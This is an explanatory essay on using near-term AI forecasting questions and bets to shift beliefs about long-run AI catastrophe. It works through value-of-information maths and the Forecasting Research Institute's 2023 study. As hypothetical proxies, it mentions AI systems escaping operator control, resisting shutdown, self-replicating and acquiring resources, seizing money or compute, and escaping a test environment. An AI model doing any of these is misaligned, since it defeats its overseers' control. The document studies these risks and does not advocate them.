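# Can short-term AI forecasts and bets change minds about long-run AI risk?

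## The problem that short-term questions are meant to solve

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) think there is a sizeable chance that AI will cause one before 2100, while others think the chance is close to zero. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, brought together a group worried about this risk and a group sceptical of it. The worried group initially put the chance at 25% and the sceptical group at 0.1%, the institute's research director told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

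One proposal for narrowing the gap is for the two sides to forecast or bet on AI developments that anyone can check within months or a few years, then revise their beliefs about the slower risk based on the results. A near-term proxy is a checkable question whose answer they take as evidence about the long-run question, which is the one they really disagree about. In August 2026, for example, five people staked $300,000 between them on whether US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). That bet is a proxy only for someone who thinks explosive growth would make catastrophe more or less likely.

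### Why waiting, arguing and ordinary bets fall short

Many of today's forecasters will be dead by 2100, and governments have to decide what to do about AI long before then. Even in 2100, people may be unable to tell whose forecast was better. Nobody will be left to check if humanity is extinct. Survival wouldn't prove that a forecast of a 20% chance of extinction was wrong, because that forecast also made survival the likely outcome.

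Argument has been tested reasonably well as a way to change minds about existential risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament for specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. Participants had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

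Bets discourage careless claims because people lose money when they are wrong, but a person who bets on the end of the world cannot collect. The usual solution is to pay the pessimist first. Econlib (2012) published a version by the economist Garett Jones for people who expect US government bonds to become worthless. The pessimist takes $1 today and, if the disaster doesn't happen, pays it back years later with interest and a little extra. Caplan (2017) applied the design to AI, paying $100 up front in return for $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still there in 2030.

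Prepayment solves the problem of collecting by turning the bet into a loan, but this makes the odds hard to interpret. Doubling the money over thirteen years comes to about 5.5% a year after inflation, and whether that is a good deal for the pessimist depends on patience as well as beliefs about doom. If, doom aside, the pessimist values $102 in a year the same as $100 today, the deal breaks even at roughly a 35% chance of doom. If the pessimist would need $105.50 instead, it breaks even at a chance of about zero. Two people with very different beliefs could therefore sign the same contract. The optimist also has to trust that the pessimist, who expects the world to end, will have the money to repay if it doesn't.

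### Hanson's betting markets

The economist Robin Hanson worked through most of these difficulties long before anyone applied them to AI. Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, complained that universities reward academics more for telling a good story than for having been right. He proposed a market in "idea futures", now usually called a prediction market, where people trade contracts on how scientific controversies will be resolved.

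A bank can set up a bet on Monday's weather by taking $10 and issuing two coupons, one worth $10 if it rains and the other worth $10 if it stays dry. The bank runs no risk, because exactly one coupon will pay. People then trade the coupons, and if the rain coupon sells for $3.20, anyone can read the price as a 32% chance of rain. For a bet on a scientific dispute, an author words the competing claims and a judging organisation agrees to give a verdict.

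Hanson imagined what this could have done for Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast, decades before geologists accepted it. Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds implying at least a 20% chance that he would be vindicated. Instead of ignoring him, his critics would have had to let that figure stand or spend money to lower it.

Hanson knew that betting markets were weakest on slow questions. He reckoned that the price on a ten-year question would move about as much from day to day as a share price, enough to keep traders interested. On longer questions, less information arrives each year, and the extra return for being right, spread over decades, may fall below what the money could earn elsewhere. A trader could also push the price the wrong way and wait for opponents to lose patience. Hanson thought few people would bet on nuclear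 war destroying most of civilisation, even if they wanted the insurance, partly because they would doubt that the banks would survive.

His answer was to link questions that resolve slowly to ones that resolve quickly. A doctoral student who wonders whether the universe is infinite picks a smaller question that bears on it. Traders would do the same, and a network of conditional offers would link the small questions to the large one. A coupon that pays only if both A and F happen makes such links possible, because a trader can use it to bet on how likely A is given F without betting on whether F will happen.

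Part of the scheme has since been tried. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015) described a market, inspired by Hanson's paper, in which people traded on which psychology studies would fail to replicate. But replications settle such bets while the traders are still around to be paid, so the market's success is little evidence that the long chains of conditional offers needed for a question about 2100 would work.

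### Tetlock's question clusters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock reached a similar conclusion in responding to critics. His Good Judgment Project had won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, and critics complained that the questions were trivial. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) accepted part of the complaint and described a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Policymakers want to know whether China will become more aggressive, but nobody can score a forecast about that. A forecast about whether Chinese and Japanese forces will clash near certain islands can be scored, but one clash reveals little about China's intentions.

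Tetlock proposed asking many such small questions in a cluster, such as questions about a clash over the islands, fishing rights in the South China Sea, Chinese defence spending and sales of drones. Each answer slightly shifts the balance of evidence. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, later wrote that each question in a good cluster should correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with the other questions, since five versions of the same warning sign provide little more information than one. Their example was a set of early signs, nominated by experts in 2015, that AI would upend white-collar work by about 2040.

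The political scientist Margaret Levi, who was in Tetlock's audience, doubted that answers to small questions would together say much about the large one, since a naval clash might be a passing reaction to a local event and reveal nothing about what China would do when it mattered. Tetlock granted that any single answer might reveal nothing, and said that the answers as a group only shift the probabilities. Her doubt seems to me harder to answer for AI than for China. Historians can check supposed signs of aggression against many past cases of states that did or did not go to war, but there has been no AI catastrophe against which to check supposed warning signs.

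Tetlock also wanted the people who lead a debate to choose the questions themselves and to say beforehand how much each answer would change their minds. In his most ambitious version, two rival camps of economists each write ten or twenty questions on which they expect to do well, and a camp wins outright if it does better on both its own questions and the other side's. He saw that leading figures might refuse because a famous pundit's admirers already expect a win, so the best plausible result would leave the pundit's reputation unchanged.

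### What a resolved question does to a probability

Both sides have to agree beforehand on the criteria for resolving a question. Someone later applies those criteria and records a yes, a no or a number. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini contrasts the claim that AIs can never reason, which nobody can refute, with the claim that an AI will never beat a human at Go, which a single match could refute. Forecasting sites have written questions with testable answers for years. Metaculus' *When will AI arrive?* (2017) launched a series with 16 of them.

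*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a proxy from climate forecasting. If the long-run question is whether climate change will kill or displace more than two billion people by 2100, knowing the average global temperature in 2040 would help answer the question but not settle it. A proxy is a crux for a particular person if that person says its answer would change their belief about the long-run question, so the same proxy can be a crux for one forecaster but not for another.

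To find cruxes, researchers collect conditional forecasts. A conditional forecast is the probability a person gives to one event on the supposition that another happens. Bayes' rule connects these numbers. With U for the catastrophe and C for a "yes" on the proxy, it reads:

P(U given C) = P(C given U) × P(U) ÷ P(C)

In an invented example, someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. The proxy is whether an AI system will escape its operators' control and do a billion dollars of damage by the end of 2028. This person gives such an incident a 60% chance if the world is heading for catastrophe and a 20% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of the incident is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 24%. If it happens, the probability of catastrophe rises to 0.06 ÷ 0.24, or 25%. If 2028 ends without one, the probability falls to 0.04 ÷ 0.76, or about 5%.

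The ratio of 60% to 20% determines how much the 10% estimate changes. If the person had thought the incident equally likely in both kinds of world, learning whether it happened would not have changed the estimate. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two made-up forecasts of explosive economic growth by 2045. In the first, the chance of such growth is 45% if AI does well on a software engineering test by 2030 and 10% if it does not. In the second, the chance is 15% whether or not the Red Sox win the World Series. Even a strong ratio is of little use when the event is extremely unlikely. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would be dramatic evidence about the risk of extinction by nuclear war, but Karger and colleagues put its probability below one in 100,000.

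In practice, researchers often directly ask forecasters for the probability of catastrophe after a "yes" and after a "no". In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a hypothetical worried forecaster who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% and gives a reassuring event a 20% chance. The forecaster would drop to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the two figures average 25%, as they must if the forecaster is consistent.

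The arithmetic is only as reliable as the numbers people put into it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that someone who states 25% may have firm evidence on both sides or almost no evidence. The second person would probably also have much less confidence in the 60% and the 20%.

### From a resolved question to a changed mind

Bayes' rule covers one step in a longer process, which can stop at any point. A person first has to learn the fact, and may then revise their view of what AI can do. That may change the probability they give to catastrophe, then how concerned they are, and finally which policies they support.

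In the institute's 2023 study, both camps expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% probability and the worried gave it 88%, yet they still disagreed enormously about the risk of catastrophe. So a proxy that only shows AI becoming more capable may confirm what both sides already believed. News about capability can even lower estimates of risk. Of six worried participants who became less worried during the project, three credited policymakers' and the public's attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

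People's concern and policy views also don't always change with their probability estimates. One sceptic told Rosenberg and colleagues that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying call for the same response, because both are far too high. Someone who thinks this way could move from 1% to 25% and still support the same laws.

Studies of forecasting measure different links, so their results are easy to misread. McCaslin and colleagues asked people how they would revise their probability of extinction if certain events happened. The answers are people's predictions of their own future beliefs. The team left it to later work to check whether people revise as they predicted, once questions start resolving in 2030. An experiment in which readers are asked about AI progress measures an earlier link, and a poll on regulation measures a later one.

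### Taking part, reading a forecast, and being wrong

Studies also differ in what participants do. Forecasters and bettors look things up, commit to a number and usually get a score. Tetlock said that even very opinionated people become a little more circumspect in tournaments. If so, the practice itself may cause the change, before any question resolves. Hanson considered the opposite danger, that people with money on one side would resist evidence for the other. He replied that academics already have such stakes and that impartial jurors could correct them, but he made an exception for issues tied to ideologies on which nearly everyone has a view. AI risk may be becoming such an issue.

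Seeing someone else's forecast requires much less of a person. Hanson imagined newspapers printing the odds on scientific disputes on the science page, as they print share prices on the business pages. Karger and colleagues proposed a randomised trial in which policymakers would see forecasts built on more and less informative questions. Readers can take in a number in seconds, but they can dismiss it just as quickly because they have staked nothing on it.

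Another experience is seeing one's own forecast fail, which is usually what people mean when they say a bet will settle an argument. Tetlock's contest between rival camps depends on it, because even losers who refuse to change their minds will look somewhat foolish. It is also the hardest of these experiences to study. Experimenters can randomly choose who enters a tournament or reads a forecast, but not who turns out to be wrong, and people whose forecasts fail probably differed from the others before they started.

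## How far a short-term answer should move a long-term belief

Some proxies would teach a forecaster far more about the long-run question than others would. Value of information (VOI) puts a number on the difference. It is how much a person expects the answer to a proxy to reduce their uncertainty about the long-run question. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, a test of whether language models can think up informative questions, write it as:

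VOI = H(p) − q × H(p1) − (1 − q) × H(p0)

Here p is the person's current probability of the long-run event, such as an AI catastrophe by 2100, and q is the probability they give to a "yes" on the proxy. Their probability of the event will become p1 if the answer is yes and p0 if it is no. H stands for entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H(x) = −x log(x) − (1 − x) log(1 − x)

The formula takes a person's uncertainty today and subtracts the uncertainty they expect to have after learning the short-term answer, weighting each possible answer by its probability. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 50% chance has one bit of uncertainty, the most a yes-or-no question allows. At 25% the uncertainty is 0.81 bits, at 1% it is 0.08, and at 0% or 100% it is zero.

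Rosenberg and colleagues use the same quantity with logarithms to base 10, which shrinks every figure by the same factor. They explain it using a rule that scores forecasters on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. VOI is the improvement in score that a forecaster expects from learning the answer.

A VOI of 0.04 bits is hard to interpret on its own. The most a person can expect to learn from any question is H(p), their current uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen, because knowing the answer would remove all of that uncertainty. Dividing VOI by H(p) gives the percent of maximum, which is the share of the uncertainty that the proxy is expected to remove.

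### A worried forecaster and a sceptic

Rosenberg and colleagues pair their hypothetical worried forecaster, who starts at 25%, with a sceptic who starts at 1%. Each has a proxy about as informative as the best one available to a typical participant in the 2023 study. The entropy formula gives these results:

| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
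| Chance of a yes on the proxy | 20% | 20% |
| Probability of catastrophe after a yes | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Probability of catastrophe after a no | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Uncertainty now | 0.811 bits | 0.081 bits |
| Expected uncertainty afterwards | 0.769 bits | 0.073 bits |
| VOI | 0.042 bits | 0.008 bits |
| Percent of maximum | 5% | 9% |

A yes would reassure the worried forecaster and cut their uncertainty to 0.34 bits. A no would raise it to 0.88 bits, because their estimate would move from 25% to 29.7%, which is closer to 50%. Learning the answer therefore reduces uncertainty only on average, and this forecaster will probably end up slightly less sure.

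Dai and colleagues reach the same total a second way, by measuring how much each answer changes the forecaster's belief and counting every change as information. By this measure, a yes gives the worried forecaster 0.18 bits and a no gives 0.008. Weighted by their probabilities, 20% and 80%, these again add up to 0.042 bits. Most of the proxy's value comes from a yes, the answer the forecaster does not expect.

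Measured in bits, the worried forecaster expects to learn more than five times as much as the sceptic, but the sceptic's question provides a larger share of what an oracle who knew the long-term answer would. Rosenberg and colleagues chose this logarithmic measure because many of their forecasters gave very low probabilities, and they think a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a rise from 15% to 18%. The other common way of scoring forecasts, squaring the error in percentage points, reverses the ranking by share. The worried forecaster's question is then worth 4.7% as much as the oracle's answer, and the sceptic's only 1.4%. A government that plans to spend in proportion to the risk might reasonably prefer squared error, since the sceptic's estimate moves by less than three percentage points whatever happens.

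Forecasters also cannot simply add up the effects of separate proxies. Overlapping warning signs move a belief less together than their separate percentages suggest, but two proxies can sometimes move it more together than apart. A forecaster might be unmoved by news of fast AI progress alone or stalled safety research alone, but alarmed by both. McCaslin and colleagues point out that forecasts on separate conditions cannot distinguish these cases, so they asked superforecasters about combinations of four answers. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about one proxy at a time, so their percentages do not show how far a full set of answers would move anyone.

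### Why nobody can expect to be persuaded

The worried forecaster's two possible later estimates average 25%, and the same rule binds anyone with consistent beliefs:

p = q × p1 + (1 − q) × p0

Someone who expects next year's news to raise their estimate already has a reason to raise it, and should do so now. The philosopher Kevin Dorst calls this by its mathematical name, the martingale property, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*.

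The rule applies to the average change, so one direction can be much more likely than the other. The worried forecaster has an 80% chance of moving up by 4.7 points and a 20% chance of moving down by 18.8, which average to zero. So a person can say "I will probably be a little more worried in 2030" without contradiction, as long as they also allow for a small chance of a much larger drop in worry.

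A sceptic's current probability also limits how far they can expect to move. A sceptic who puts the long-term risk at 1% and gives the proxy a 20% chance cannot consistently say that a yes would raise their estimate above 5%, because their expected estimate would then exceed 1% even if a no lowered it to zero. More generally, the chance of ever reaching some higher probability is at most the current probability divided by the higher one. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a forecaster at one in a million, who must think there is at most one chance in a thousand of ever learning something that raises the estimate to 0.1%.

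This affects the two camps in the 2023 study differently, because they started at 0.1% and 25%. The sceptic can give no more than a 0.4% chance to ever moving to 25%. The worried forecaster can consistently give a chance of about 75% to ending up at 0.1%, because they already think catastrophe probably won't happen. A sceptic who says that only something extraordinary would change their mind may therefore just be applying this arithmetic. Anyone who predicts that events before 2030 will persuade the sceptics disagrees with them about what will happen by then.

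### Startling events that probably won't happen

People often answer "what would change your mind?" by naming something dramatic. Suppose the sceptic at 1% names an event that would raise their estimate to 50%, but gives it a one in 10,000 chance of happening. The VOI is about 0.0002 bits, or 0.3% of the maximum. If the event didn't happen, the sceptic's estimate would barely change, since they expected that all along. The less dramatic proxy in the table would raise the estimate only to 3.37%, but its VOI is about thirty times as high because it is much more likely to happen.

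Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags and rank them separately. Red flags help people decide in advance when to raise an alarm, and a government might want a plan for one even if it never expects to use the plan. But because these events are unlikely, a person who waits for one before reconsidering will probably still hold the same opinion in 2030.

An event that has no bearing on the long-run question, such as a Red Sox win, has a value of information (VOI) of zero even if it has a realistic chance of happening. In the data files of the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository, a sceptic with the alias Eve gave a 15% chance to a question about deadly or costly AI-assisted cyberattacks, but would have kept a 3% forecast of catastrophe whatever the answer.

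### Measuring whether two people will converge

VOI concerns one person's beliefs. Value of discrimination (VOD) concerns two people, and measures how much the answer to a proxy should narrow or widen the gap between them. Rosenberg and colleagues define it as the disagreement now minus the expected disagreement after the proxy resolves. If two people currently give catastrophe the probabilities a and b, which a yes would change to a1 and b1 and a no to a0 and b0, then:

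VOD = D(a, b) − r × D(a1, b1) − (1 − r) × D(a0, b0)

D measures how much two people disagree. It is the sum of what each would gain in logarithmic score by adopting the other's probability if the other is right. This equals the difference between their probabilities multiplied by the difference between their log odds.

r is a compromise between the two people's estimates of the chance of a yes. Rosenberg and colleagues convert each estimate to odds, multiply the two together, take the square root and convert the result back to a probability. If one person's estimate is 99% and the other's is 1%, the compromise is 50%.

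Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with Alice and Bob, who disagree about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities. Alice puts the chance of AGI at 99% and the chance of doom at 60%, whether or not AGI arrives. Bob puts both chances at 1%, but would raise his chance of doom to 60% if AGI arrived and lower it to 0.4% if it did not. Their disagreement today is 1.28 on the logarithmic scale. It would fall to zero with AGI and rise to about 1.5 without it. If they compromise on a 50% chance of AGI, the expected disagreement is a little under 0.8, so the VOD is about 0.5, or 40% of their initial disagreement. They call a proxy with a positive VOD a convergent crux, and one with a negative VOD a divergent crux.

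But neither Alice nor Bob accepts that 50%. Alice is nearly certain that AGI will arrive and that Bob will then agree with her, so she expects the gap of 59 points to shrink to less than one. Bob is nearly certain that it won't arrive and knows that this wouldn't change Alice's mind, so he expects the gap to stay at 59 points. The 40% applies to an imaginary observer whose belief is halfway between theirs.

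### A limit on expected convergence

Now suppose that two people give the proxy the same probability, q. Each person's possible future beliefs average out to their present belief, and subtracting one person's equation from the other's gives:

q × (a1 − b1) + (1 − q) × (a0 − b0) = a − b

The expected size of the gap can't be smaller than today's gap. If we count the gap as negative when the two people swap places, its expected value equals today's gap. So if the same person stays higher whatever the answer, the expected size is the same as today's. If one answer would make them swap places, the expected size is larger, because size is positive whoever is higher.

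Both forecasters in the table gave their proxy a 20% chance. Suppose they had been thinking of the same event, and that a yes would reassure the worried forecaster and alarm the sceptic. They start 24 points apart. A yes would bring them within 3 points of each other, but a no is four times as likely and would leave them 29 points apart. The average gap, weighted by those chances, would still be 24 points.

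The limit also holds under the definition Rosenberg and colleagues use. When both people give the proxy the same probability, the compromise r equals that probability. Because D is convex, its average over the two answers can't be less than its value today, so VOD is zero or negative. Their measure is stricter, however. The expected gap in percentage points stays the same unless an answer could reverse which person gives the higher estimate, but on the logarithmic scale it grows whenever an answer would move either of them. For the two forecasters it grows by about 30%, because a no would increase the ratio of the worried forecaster's estimate to the sceptic's from 25 to more than 70.

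Two people can therefore expect to converge only if they disagree about the proxy itself. The amount by which one person expects the other to move is the product of two numbers:

(my chance of a yes − your chance of a yes) × (your probability after a yes − your probability after a no)

If either number is zero, I expect your belief to stay the same on average. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example in which both are large. One person puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 40%. They agree that extinction would be about 90% likely if explosive economic growth occurred by 2030, and less than 1% likely otherwise. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which the first person puts at 1% and the second at 44%. Each expects the other to move almost all the way to their own view, and learning whether the growth occurred would remove about 99% of their disagreement on the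 logarithmic measure.

Two people need to disagree about a proxy to bet on it. If both give it a 20% chance, there are no odds at which both would expect to gain. They also have no reason to expect the answer to bring their long-term beliefs closer together.

People who agree about what the evidence would mean, but disagree about the long-term risk, will also disagree about the proxy. In the earlier illustration of Bayes' rule, the incident has a 60% chance in a world heading for catastrophe and a 20% chance otherwise. A worried person who puts catastrophe at 25% must then give the incident a 30% chance, and a sceptic at 1% must give it about 20%. The sceptic expects the worried person to come down by 3.4 points on average, while the worried person expects the sceptic to rise by only 0.2. The VOD is about 8% of their disagreement, even though the incident is three times as likely in a world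 heading for catastrophe. It is therefore not surprising that one of the best cruxes in the 2023 study was expected to remove only about 5% of the disagreement.

Conversely, if two people give very different probabilities of catastrophe but the same probability for a proxy, they must disagree about how the proxy bears on catastrophe, unless both think it irrelevant. Asking them to explain that disagreement may be more useful than waiting for the proxy to resolve.

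### How reasonable people can move apart

Two people with opposing views can see the same evidence and both become more confident without either being irrational, though observers tend to conclude that at least one of them is. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows this using networks of the beliefs that connect a hypothesis to the evidence. It identifies when people who apply Bayes' rule correctly should both strengthen their opposing beliefs and when both should weaken them. Their earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, reports simulations in which such polarization was relatively common among the models considered.

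Polarization cannot happen in the simplest case. If both people accept the 60% and the 20%, news of the incident triples each person's odds of catastrophe, and both become more worried. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) describes an earlier proof that people who follow Bayes' rule cannot polarize on a question whose possible answers are finite in number and lie along a single scale. The paper shows that when beliefs about several questions are involved, people can polarize on all of them at once.

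How the passage of AI regulation should change a belief about long-term risk depends on a second question, namely what prompts governments to act. Rosenberg and colleagues note that new rules might reduce the risk, but that their passage could also be a sign that AI had developed in worrying ways. Suppose the proxy is whether a strict AI safety law passes by 2028, and two people agree on these invented figures. If governments act with foresight, the law has a 60% chance of passing in a safe world and a 20% chance in a world heading for catastrophe. If governments act only after serious accidents, the law has a 20% chance in the safe world and a 60% chance in the dangerous one, where accidents are more common.

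The sceptic, who starts at 1%, is 90% sure that governments act with foresight. The worried person, who starts at 25%, thinks this only 10% likely. When the law passes, the sceptic falls to 0.4% and the worried person rises to 44%. Neither has made a mistake, and they agree about everything except how governments behave. If the law had not passed, they would have moved towards each other, to 1.7% and 16%. A better-worded proxy, such as whether the law will pass before any serious AI accident, could avoid the problem.

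People may also have different events in mind when they answer the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues consider the question "Will an AI resist being shut down?" Someone who thinks AI is dangerous might picture a system holding out against powerful governments, while someone who doesn't might picture a trivial case that only technically meets the criteria. Their conditional forecasts then assume different events, and if the real event resembles what one of them pictured, the other can fairly say they meant something else.

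How closely people examine the evidence also matters. *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) models two people who receive the same signal. In the model, they can polarize only if one takes in just the first part of the signal and the other examines all of it. Each person's starting beliefs determine how much of it they find worth examining. For an AI proxy, the first part might be a headline that a model escaped its test environment, and the rest might be a technical report explaining that the testers had left the environment unsecured.

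None of this lets a person predict which way their own beliefs will move. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that differing background beliefs of the kind Jern and colleagues studied cannot make it rational to polarize in a foreseeable direction, because the martingale property still applies. In the example of the law, each person's possible future estimates still average out to their present one. However, Dorst proves that predictable polarization can be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the rational response to it is not obvious. Much of the evidence about AI risk seems to be of this kind. For example, even if clear criteria settle whether the law passed, people still have to work out what its passage means.

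### Theories that agree until late

People can also give nearly every proxy the same probability because their theories differ only about what happens near the end. One example is the long-running dispute over "takeoff", the passage from AI that is about as capable as people to AI that is far more capable. On the sudden view, progress looks fairly ordinary until a system can improve itself, and then everything changes within months or even days. On the gradual view, AI improves steadily and visibly transforms the economy over years. Both sides can expect next year's models to write better code and attract more investment, so the limit on expected convergence applies and these predictions give them nothing to bet on. Paul Christiano, who argued for the gradual view, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued for the sudden one, eventually bet on a mathematics competition.

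Forecasters show the same pattern. Rosenberg and colleagues report that in the institute's earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI developments but disagreed about extinction. In the 2023 study, they asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Both dates are after 2030, so people in either group can expect that it won't have happened by then.

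The events that would distinguish the theories tend to be part of the takeoff itself. One question in the study asked whether the computing power needed to match the best results in some major field of AI would fall a hundredfold within a single month. A yes would be strong evidence for the sudden view, but it might leave very little time to act. Each month without such a drop is only weak evidence against that view. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of a sudden takeoff within twenty years, equally likely in any of them. One year without a takeoff lowers the estimate to 49%, and it takes ten such years to lower it to 33%.

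The theory that nothing unusual will happen until it is too late can lose support before then if its supporters make vague forecasts, even though critics may suspect it was built to avoid refutation. Suppose that gradualists give 90% to steady progress on each of three measures, while believers in a sudden takeoff, who expect that almost anything could happen beforehand, give each only 50%. If all three come true and are independent, Bayes' rule shifts the odds towards the gradual view by a factor of nearly six, and an observer who began undecided should give the sudden view about 15%. The two sides could also have bet on those measures at any odds between 50% and 90%. But believers in a sudden takeoff can legitimately give steady progress 90% as well, in which case three correct forecasts would not shift the odds between the two views.

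## What forecasters say would change their minds

In April and May 2023, the 22 participants in a Forecasting Research Institute study spent eight weeks looking for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the danger from AI by 2100. The institute ran the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the results in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

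The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them. The institute picked people who disagreed and seemed likely to argue well, so neither group represents AI experts or forecasters in general.

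Participants read background material and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks they also had a call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants and researchers suggested about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, then asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four more carefully written questions.

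By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. This small convergence was partly due to the growing attention to AI risk that spring. None of the worried participants raised their estimates, and almost as many sceptics lowered theirs as raised them.

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains why the two sides still disagree, because each side could list most of the other's best arguments. However, a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the worried group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right.

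### The events that would move each side

For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the chance of catastrophe if it were. The table shows each group's median answers for seven of the questions. The "share", or percent of maximum, is how much of their uncertainty about catastrophe participants expect the answer to remove.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance | Worried: risk after a yes | Worried: share | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk after a yes | Sceptics: share |
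|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 2.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2.0% | 2% | 0.20% | 0% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 1.5% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| An evaluator finds dangerous autonomous capabilities | 25% | 25% | 1.4% | 1% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
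| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 0.4% | 5% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 0% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.5% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0.10% | 0% |

The medians in a row can come from different people, so they need not fit together as one person's beliefs would.

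The worried group mostly wanted to know about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. A theoretical solution would lower their median estimate to 2% but hardly change the typical sceptic's. Many sceptics thought extinction unlikely because killing everyone is hard, so they cared more about progress in lethal technology. They would also have learned something if an AI swung an election on its own initiative, or if a developer had to shut down an expensive system that had started seizing money or computing power. Of the questions resolving by 2030, none was among the five most informative for both groups, so research that answered all the worried group's questions could leave the sceptics' views unchanged.

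The shares are small partly because people within a group disagreed about which questions mattered. Each person's own best question scored higher, at about 5% for the typical worried participant and 9.5% for the typical sceptic. Those figures are probably slightly too high, because when someone gives more than thirty hurried answers, the question that looks most informative is likely to be one where they happened to overstate how much they would change their mind.

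### A shared crux that could widen the gap

The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". METR, called ARC Evals at the time, is an organisation that tests whether leading AI systems could cause catastrophes. Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant, while the runner-up was best for seven.

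The pair in the middle of the ranking went by the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Yael and Blake start 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes would widen the gap to about 30 points, because Yael's worry would rise a lot and Blake's hardly at all. A no would narrow it to about 19. Using a compromise 22% chance of a yes, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to remove 5.35% of the disagreement on their logarithmic measure. The gap would shrink by about one percentage point on average.

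Even that one point depends on whose forecast is right. Blake thinks the question will very likely resolve no, and so expects Yael's estimate to fall by almost two points on average. Yael expects the gap to stay the same, since Yael's own possible estimates average 22.9% and Blake's would barely change either way. The convergence the study describes is, in this case, a sceptic's expectation that a worried person will become less worried when nothing alarming happens.

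The group medians show much the same thing. If the evaluators found these capabilities, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but sceptics gave such a finding only a 1% chance. The worried group disagreed about what it would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, while others would be reassured that evaluators were good enough to catch the problem in time. One participant wrote that the two effects might cancel out.

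Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why the best crux did so little, including that seven years is a small part of the time until 2100 and that there may be better questions nobody thought of. Another finding suggests that much of the disagreement is about timing. When they asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the death of half of humanity or a collapse in well-being, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. For the period before 2100, the figures were 35% and 7.6%. Someone who thinks the danger is real but will come mainly in later centuries has no strong reason to change their mind in 2030.

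### Questions that moved neither side

Six questions had no informational value for the median person in either group. One was whether US growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Many participants saw no clear link between economic growth and catastrophe, though growth often comes up in arguments about AI. Others pointed out that the US had grown that fast in the late 1990s without advanced AI.

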